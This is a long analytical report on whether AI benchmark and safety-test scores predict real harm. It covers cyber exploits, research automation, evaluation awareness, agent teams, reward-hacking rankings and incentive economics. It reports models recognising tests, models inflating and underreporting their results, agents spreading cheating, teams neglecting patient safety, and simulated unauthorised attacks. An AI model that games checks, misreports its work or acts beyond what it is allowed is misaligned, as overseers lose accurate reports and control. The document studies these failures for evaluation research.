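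The evidence is much stronger for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In Anthropic's own tests on real software, Mythos Preview often built exploits that earlier models rarely managed.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulated network, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every earlier model had failed each time. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit. A company's real network has staff who watch for intruders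 and respond, so success in a simulation may not carry over.

Epoch AI had no public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to be useful, so it used the number of flaws that organisations disclosed. Across 21 notable organisations, serious disclosures exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports about 1,300 in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

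These counts of disclosed flaws reflect both the model's ability and the effort people put into searching. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If organisations searched several times as hard as before, they could have found several times as many flaws even with an older model. The counts also don't measure harm, since people usually look for flaws to fix them before an attacker finds them.

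Curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, is a harder test. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and thought the new model's advantage came more from raising fewer false positives and judging which flaws mattered.

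If that is right, the April announcement was late for one of the two skills, because models already in general use, with no restriction like Glasswing, could find many of the same flaws. This is closer to a missed harm than to a false alarm, but it counts as a missed harm only if attackers used those models to do damage they could not have done otherwise.

Evidence about cyberattacks is mixed. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable rise in the share of American adults who experienced one. Such polls are useful for detecting a general surge but poor at detecting rare attacks on companies or infrastructure, which could do great damage without changing many people's answers.

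*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, shows a steep increase in reported attacks that involved AI:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to November 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks involving AI | 27 | 80 | 177 |
| Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself | 0 | 13 | 79 |
| Share | 0% | 16% | 45% |

The compilers stress that they count published reports, so part of the rise may come from closer attention. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 incidents since 2023. Closer attention less easily explains the rise in the last row's share, unless investigators also became better at recognising AI's part in an attack. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research from that summer in which AI made attacks faster and more numerous but left the methods much the same.

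The exploit scores therefore seem to reflect a real ability, but it is too early to call the gap between scores and damage a false alarm or a missed harm. Anthropic also affected the comparison by restricting Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a head start and may have prevented some attacks.

### Automated AI research

Developers watch for models that can do AI research because such models could bring their successors sooner and leave less time to test them. Scores for related skills have risen quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026.

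AI agents also do well on research tasks with a fixed target. The nanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs, some lasting eight days, with 18 models. The company reported that agents beat its human baseline.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no fixed target. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for a leading conference. They clearly rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

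The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they failed at deciding what would count as a good answer and when to abandon an approach. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A second attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

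In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain over the starting point, or 35% when the scoring ignored how much the new method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

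Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their own reasoning included the point that this would inflate the score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. A developer who relied on a model's account of its own research would overestimate its ability, so people need to check the answers even in an open-ended test.

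These experiments are small, with one covering two papers and the other a single training method. The graders in the first experiment knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Neither experiment gives a clear result for the latest models. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Owen and Bye's task, but it had probably learned the human method from its training data and partly rebuilt it. Such a test stops working once a new model's training data includes the answer, and researchers then need another unpublished discovery.

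A trigger tied to task length or to the speedrun would probably have given a false alarm by mid-2026, since agents that did well on such measures could not do the research. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. The evidence from these experiments supports that judgment for automation. Acceleration is harder to judge, because models that cannot replace researchers may still make them much faster, and a trigger that waited for full automation would miss this.

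### Software development

Trials with working programmers give more direct evidence about acceleration. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers and had them list 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

That result soon went out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) ran a larger version of the study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

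| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't show that AI saved time. METR still thinks AI saved time, and more than it measured, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest savings were often missing. More developers now refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, a saving of 90%. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others.

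Like METR's trial, the Kenyan livestock survey probably missed its most extreme cases, but in the trial this problem grew as the technology improved. A company that compared rising test scores with the trial's raw results would find a mismatch caused partly by the trial itself.

Records of ordinary work avoid this kind of selection but have no comparison group. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex software between April 2025 and June 2026. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, which measure the effort needed to reproduce a change, not its value.

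Models are still worse at completing real work to a professional standard than benchmarks suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The gap exists partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. A report that meets two-thirds of its requirements may save its author a good deal of time, but someone still has to find and fix what is wrong with it.

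In early 2025, high coding scores seemed to be a misleading sign that AI would speed up software work. A year later, it looked more as if the scores had risen before the work sped up. Faster programming isn't a harm in itself, but it is one way AI could speed up AI research before any model can do that research alone.

### Tests that every new model passes

A test meant to rule out danger is most useful when a model fails it. A model that cannot answer basic questions about a hazardous subject is unlikely to be much help to an attacker. A pass is less informative, because a model may answer correctly and still not help anyone. Researchers call a test saturated once every new model passes it, because it no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest.

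Suppose that 2 of 20 models are dangerous. At first, six models pass the test, including both dangerous ones. A third of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with a tenth of all models, so a pass makes danger 3.3 times as likely as before. If all 20 later pass, the share among them is the same tenth. In Clarke's terms, the trigger now always fires, so q is 1 and r, the chance of a missed harm, is 0. The lift becomes

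(p − r)/(pq) = p/p = 1

which is the value for dice. The test's hit rate has meanwhile stayed at a perfect 100%. A developer who reported only the hit rate would not reveal that the test had become useless.

A test can saturate well below 100%, because some questions have faulty wording or no correct answer. Epoch AI treated 95% as the highest achievable score for one cyber benchmark. For another it used 65%, after the designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could be exploited in the way the task required. A model that scored 63% on the second benchmark would have almost no room for improvement, although a reader would expect it to have plenty.

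Saturation also confused the debate about Mythos. Many benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models looked alike. Some early comparisons also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos. Newer, harder benchmarks then showed a clear difference. On one unsaturated set of complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, Mythos 5 36.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%.

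The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a newer exam, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that experts chose for their potential use as weapons. A score of 31% is higher than the median expert's, and the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other. Such a test can show that these models have similar knowledge, but not which of them, if any, is more dangerous to release.

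Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. The Beam results for the Virology Capabilities Test leave out 172 of its 279 questions because they require images. The remaining 107 are a weak test of whether a model can interpret what a user sees in the laboratory, an ability that may matter a good deal to a novice whose experiment has failed.

Harder tests restore the differences between models, but they help only if they are also closer to the harm. The newer cyber benchmarks require a model to produce a working exploit, which is part of a real attack. A harder biology exam could show which model knows most, but not whether a novice can use that knowledge, which was the step that failed in Hong and colleagues' trial. More realistic tests also take much longer. Two new models arrived during that trial, which ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February.

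### Early alarms and false alarms

A more favourable reading of all these gaps is that a high score may describe harm that is about to happen. The warning would then be useful because it comes before the harm, and waiting for damage to provide firm evidence would leave no time to prepare. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues along these lines that policymakers should treat the cyber results, and how fast they are improving, as a national security risk that calls for urgent action.

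The best evidence for this view comes from cybersecurity. Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real ones by 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scores about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Developers can restrict access to a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If the lag holds, the best closed models' scores today predict what will be available without restrictions in about half a year.

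This prediction is about access to an ability, and damage may follow much later or not at all. It is still useful because someone can check it. A warning without a date is much harder to assess. If a high virology score is taken to mean that novices will eventually be able to do the work, no trial can disprove that, because any negative result can be explained by saying the trial was run too early.

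A lead time also has to be long enough for a response but short enough to justify one. Half a year may be enough to fix the most important flaws in widely used software, but not to run a laboratory trial, publish the results and redesign a set of safeguards. If the lead were ten years, restrictions that began with the first high score would burden legitimate researchers for years, and the methods of attack and defence would change in the meantime.

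The developer trials show that the gap can close within about a year, but not that it always will. Programmers can run an AI's code and see at once whether it works, and millions of them practise with these tools every day. Someone growing cells may wait days to learn that a step failed, and may never find out why. The delay between a good score and a practical result could therefore be much longer in biology than in software. Four subjects are also too few to estimate how often a high score leads to a practical result.

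Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would be the most direct way to check whether the virology score was an early warning. If it was, the group with AI should now do clearly better than the group without it. The new trial would need about 640 participants, more than four times as many as the original. That number assumes 6.6% of people would still finish without AI, and it would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level.

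## Behaviour in safety tests compared with behaviour in use

Scores from behaviour evaluations, such as tests of how often a model deceives users or cheats on tasks, can be accurate for the test but misrepresent how the model behaves in deployment. The model may recognise the test and behave differently, people may use the model in a different setting, the average may hide the worst cases, or the score may measure something other than safety.

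### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the term evaluation awareness for cases where a model's reasoning or answers depend on cues that someone is testing it. Test results from such a model have a weakness similar to that of speed camera readings, which are correct but include drivers who slow down because they know where the camera is.

Researchers look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity, in its answers when asked whether a transcript is a test, and in remarks it makes while reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple classifier could use internal activity to tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

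Williams and colleagues made the other two measurements on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, replays in which GPT-5.2 rewrote the last reply, and six groups of conventional tests.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
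| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The copy told tests from real conversations mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

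The first row probably overstates the problem. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, a model that identifies a test when asked may not have noticed it while doing the task. Remarks in the model's reasoning are better evidence that it noticed, but they leave out cases where it noticed and didn't say so.

Anthropic's models also recognise tests at high rates. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was in a test 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found this awareness "so strong" in Claude Opus 4.6 that it could not assess the model properly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for this reason.

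Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In one experiment that the Longterm Wiki describes, researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it treat tests more like real conversations. The model then mentioned being tested in between 0% and 40% of cases, down from about 80%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. OpenAI also says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But *A Model Organism* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effect of altering internal activity in this way varied in size and direction between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers.

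These results are compatible because a model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. Altering internal activity can damage a model in ways unrelated to awareness, so a rise in misbehaviour is stronger evidence of awareness's role if a random alteration of the same size does not produce it.

A little algebra shows how recognition and behaviour combine. Let a be the share of test prompts that a model treats as tests, and d the share of prompts in real use that it treats as tests. Let m₁ be how often it misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and m₀ how often it misbehaves otherwise. If the prompts are alike in other ways, then

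rate in use − rate in test = (a − d)(m₀ − m₁)

Suppose a model treats 80% of test prompts and no real prompts as tests. If it misbehaves on 5% of the prompts it treats as real and none of those it treats as tests, its misbehaviour rate will be 1% in testing and 5% in use. If it misbehaves equally often on both kinds of prompt, the test score will match the rate in use, even if the model recognises every test. If it misbehaves more often on prompts it treats as tests, perhaps because it responds to them as fiction, the score will overstate the danger. The worst case for a trigger is a model that recognises every test and always behaves well in one, because it would score zero however it behaved in use.

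### One agent and a team of agents

Most behaviour tests involve one model and one user, but companies increasingly deploy agents in teams. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They repeated this with five Claude models, about 30 times for each arrangement.

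In one job, the agents were asked to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

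Teams of agents generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The earlier results therefore don't show that more capable models generally make worse teams. A company couldn't predict its team's behaviour from either the single-agent score or the team's results on another task.

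Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team kept to their own part of the software and were less likely than single agents to test the whole system, notice that it missed patients or try to fix the problem. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 3.9 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and attempted a fix, so these behaviours explained 84% of the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

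An AI model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts after the researchers had told it how each run turned out. That could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. The tests of remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the teams directly. On the sepsis task, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the team's score by 26.4 points. Adding a written safety specification increased the total gain to 31.8 points. Making the agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

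All the models were Claude models, and the researchers had chosen jobs where earlier work had found a gap. They also treated the single agent's choice as the correct one, although a hospital might reasonably choose a different balance between missed cases and cost. The size of the gap will therefore differ elsewhere. In another test, with ten consulting projects, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap, but the gap was smaller for most of the other models.

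Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing one agent at a time would miss nearly all of this cheating.

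A model's behaviour also depends on its setting, including the wording of its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that stricter instructions against cheating reduced cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models, though four of the models cheated more. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived. OpenAI also changed the standing instructions during those periods, so the effects of the model and its setting are hard to separate.

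### Averages that hide the worst cases

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how much inconsistency an average score can hide. Its exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, in 136 groups of four close variants. A model counts as consistent on a group only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

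The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the consistency measure. Small differences between models on single tries were much larger on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. On consistency, they scored 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points.

Some of the lost consistency is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on every try would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The leading models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the loss came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. Repeating a test exposes the occasional failures, but a tester has to think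 of asking a question to find out that a model always gets it wrong.

The exam tests ability, mostly in reading images, rather than safety. Its designers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores would be higher on a random set of easy questions. Human volunteers got 90.8% right on a single try at the original version of each question, but they were not asked to repeat it 16 times.

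A safety benchmark that reports only the average refusal rate would give the same score to two models that fail in different ways. Suppose each model gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests. The first fails at random, so someone who asks 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The second fails only on one kind of request, which makes up 1% of the dangerous requests, and anyone who finds that kind gets a harmful answer every time.

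### Safety scores that track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure safety. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They compared dozens of chat models' safety benchmark scores with the models' general capabilities and training compute. If a safety score rises and falls with capability, a developer can improve it just by building a more capable model.

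Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues added that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that measures nothing would also correlate weakly with capability. The models they tested are now old, but Desai and colleagues' finding about bias and reasoning scores shows that the problem has lasted.

A high correlation doesn't make a safety test worthless, because some kinds of safety do depend on ability. A model that knows more medicine may give less dangerous medical advice. Someone setting a trigger needs to know whether the safety score adds anything to a capability score they already have. Statisticians can estimate this with a partial correlation. If S is the safety score, C is capability and H is the number of incidents, it is

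(r_SH − r_SC × r_CH) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_CH²))

where r_SH is the correlation between S and H, and so on. Suppose the safety score and capability each have a correlation of −0.5 with incidents, and 0.9 with each other. The partial correlation is then about −0.13, so the safety score adds very little. These numbers are invented.

A safety score could also be highest for the models that most need safeguards. This would happen if the score simply tracked capability and more capable models could do more damage.

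### Whether a cheating score predicts incidents

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety and security testing company Gray Swan, shows how far models can differ on one behaviour score. Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, or cheating, measures how often an agent satisfies a check without doing the task properly or crosses a boundary on the way, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up shared storage and deleted a large file another team was using.

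| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the best models is uncertain. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

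*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the case for caring about these scores in its title. Faisal reports some support for this claim. Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In addition, the breach at Hugging Face in July began with a cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the scorer. The breach shows that cheating can lead to a real incident, but a single incident can't show that models which cheat more cause more incidents.

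A low score also may not carry over to other tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on versions where an honest solution was harder to find. The ranking changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

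Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in a more dangerous setting. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers turned off the filters that normally block such attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which tops Gray Swan's table, is a later version, so the two results don't contradict each other. Running both tests on the same version would show whether good behaviour on ordinary tasks extends to cybersecurity.

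To test whether the ranking predicts incidents, researchers would have to fix the ranking in advance and follow the models in use. They would need to count every task, including those without incidents, and compare models doing similar work. They would also need one definition of cheating, applied by people who didn't know the scores. Definitions and detection methods greatly affect the measured rate of cheating. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, while two earlier audits of similar cybersecurity tests had found it in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful ones. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

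With the 20 models in Gray Swan's test, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be at least about 0.45 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold should be higher still, because models from the same developer share training methods and so aren't fully independent. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, made all of the top seven. The cheating score should also predict incidents better than a simple alternative, such as the developer's name or a general capability score.

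The study would have to be large. If one model caused an incident in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and another in 2 of every 10,000, researchers would need to follow about 250,000 tasks with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Outsiders currently have only limited data on how AI systems behave in use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and rated 121 of the full set as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection, like other incident databases, does not record the uses that went well.

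### Tests built from real conversations

Replaying real conversations addresses several of these problems. Williams and colleagues' replays looked no more like tests than real use did (see the table on evaluation awareness). The mix of conversations is also roughly the same as in real use, so the replays give an estimated rate instead of a score on unusual prompts.

The replays predicted changes between models better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of banned content changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times, about the same as chance. The difficult prompts show how a model handles known trouble spots, which may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary conversations.

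Williams and colleagues also traced the sources of their errors. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the rates seen in use. For some kinds of misbehaviour the replay did not, mainly because the replay software differed from the real product. They estimate that with a faithful copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Changes in what users asked for mattered less than the researchers had expected.

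Agents are harder to replay because they change files and call on outside services. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems would be unsafe, so the researchers had another model imitate the services' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used its coding agent. A judging model was shown pairs of sessions and asked to pick the real one. At first, it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model gained access to the original code and records of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is good evidence that the imitated sessions are realistic, though forecasts based on realistic sessions can still be wrong.

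The main study left out business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files. It also replayed only one reply at a time. Its forecasts therefore apply best to ordinary chat, and they assume people will use the new model much as they used the old one. But a model with a new ability may attract people who want to do things that appear in no earlier conversation.

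Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that outsiders rarely have access to real conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a substitute called WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The typical error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance and good enough for a rough outside check on a developer's forecasts. It would not be enough to check Gray Swan's ranking, because WildChat contains conversations with chatbots, while Gray Swan tests agents that carry out tasks.

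## What developers gain by moving the metric

Rainfall insurance limits moral hazard because farmers cannot change the rain, but an AI developer can lower its model's danger score, either by making the model less dangerous or by changing something that affects only the score. Both avoid the cost of the response that a high score would trigger, and changing only the score is often cheaper. Economists worked out the consequences of this kind of choice by studying how employers pay workers.

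### Paying for one task among several

Many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who would respond strongly to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained that most jobs contain several tasks, and employers can measure some much better than others. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test results, for example, they may teach less of what the tests leave out.

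Suppose each extra hour on the measured task takes k hours away from the unmeasured one. An extra hour is worth B₁ to the employer on the measured task and B₂ on the unmeasured one. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per measured hour is

B₁ − kB₂

A safety team might divide its time between running a standard test and looking for dangers that nobody has listed. If an hour of looking is worth three times as much as an hour of testing, and each extra hour of testing takes half an hour away from looking, the best bonus for testing is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Any reward for testing is therefore worse than none.

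In the most extreme case, the team doesn't care how its hours are divided and will work some of them without a bonus. Say it would willingly work ten hours, five on testing and five on the other task, and the value of its work is the product of the two, or 25. A bonus for testing raises the total to 14 hours, but the team spends all of them on testing, so the value falls to 14 × 0 = 0. A fixed wage therefore produces more value, even though the team works fewer hours. This result depends on the team caring enough to work without a bonus, so it doesn't apply to a developer that would do nothing for safety unless pushed.

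### When the measure points in the wrong direction

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) uses a model with several tasks to describe any performance measure by two properties. Distortion is how far the mix of effort the measure rewards differs from the mix the employer wants. Risk is how much the measure varies for reasons outside the worker's control. A simplified version with only distortion can be written in a few lines.

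Let a developer put effort a₁ into making a model safer and a₂ into work that affects only the score. Together these form the vector a. Real safety improves by f·a and the metric by g·a, where f and g list how much each kind of effort contributes. Effort costs |a|²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. If an improvement of one point on the metric is worth b to the developer, it chooses a to maximise

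b(g·a) − |a|²/2

The solution is a = bg. The developer works in the direction of the metric, and f has no influence on its choice. The net gain, real safety minus the cost of the effort, is

b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

This is largest when b = (f·g)/|g|². Since f·g = |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions, the largest gain is

(f·g)²/(2|g|²) = (|f|²/2) × cos²θ

If someone could reward real safety directly, the developer would choose a = f, for a net gain of |f|²/2. The best attainable gain is therefore cos²θ times this ideal, so half the gain is lost at an angle of 45 degrees and all of it at 90 degrees.

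Suppose f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2). Only the first kind of effort makes the model safer, but the second moves the metric twice as much. The angle θ between f and g is about 63 degrees, so cos²θ is 1/5.

| Strength of incentive, b | Effort (a₁, a₂) | Improvement in metric | Improvement in safety | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the best) | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.8) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
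| 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Direct reward for safety | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best result is 20% of the ideal, and the incentive does more harm than good above a strength of 0.4. Someone who saw only the metric would rate the first and last rows as equal, although safety improves five times as much in the last.

Safety still improves in every row because effort on the score is wasted but does no harm. Such effort could do harm if, for example, training on a test's questions taught a model to hide a problem. If each unit of a₂ reduced real safety by half a unit, f would be (1, −0.5) and f·g would be 0, so no positive incentive would produce a net gain.

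Random noise in the score, Baker's second property, lowers the gain further. If the noise has variance σ² and the developer's risk aversion is ρ, the best strength becomes (f·g)/(|g|² + ρσ²). In the example, a ρσ² of 5 halves both the best strength and the gain.

Nobody has measured θ for an AI safety test, and past data may not reveal it. A score can track harm closely for years while no costly response depends on it, because developers have no reason to put effort into a₂. Once a costly response depends on the score, developers change their mix of effort, and the old correlation no longer reliably shows how well the score tracks harm.

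A threshold also gives developers more reason to move the metric when their models are just over it. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million, and lowering a score by one point without reducing the danger costs $2 million. A developer whose model is 10 points over the threshold can spend $20 million to avoid spending $50 million. One whose model is 40 points over would have to spend $80 million, so it installs the safeguards. Economists look for the same effect in taxes by checking for bunching, an unusually large number of incomes just below the level where a tax jumps.

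### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen is the best-documented case of effort spent only on improving a test score. American regulators measured nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, while a car ran through a fixed cycle on rollers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the cycle from signs such as the car's speed, running time and steering wheel position. The emission controls worked fully during the test and much less on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. In September 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

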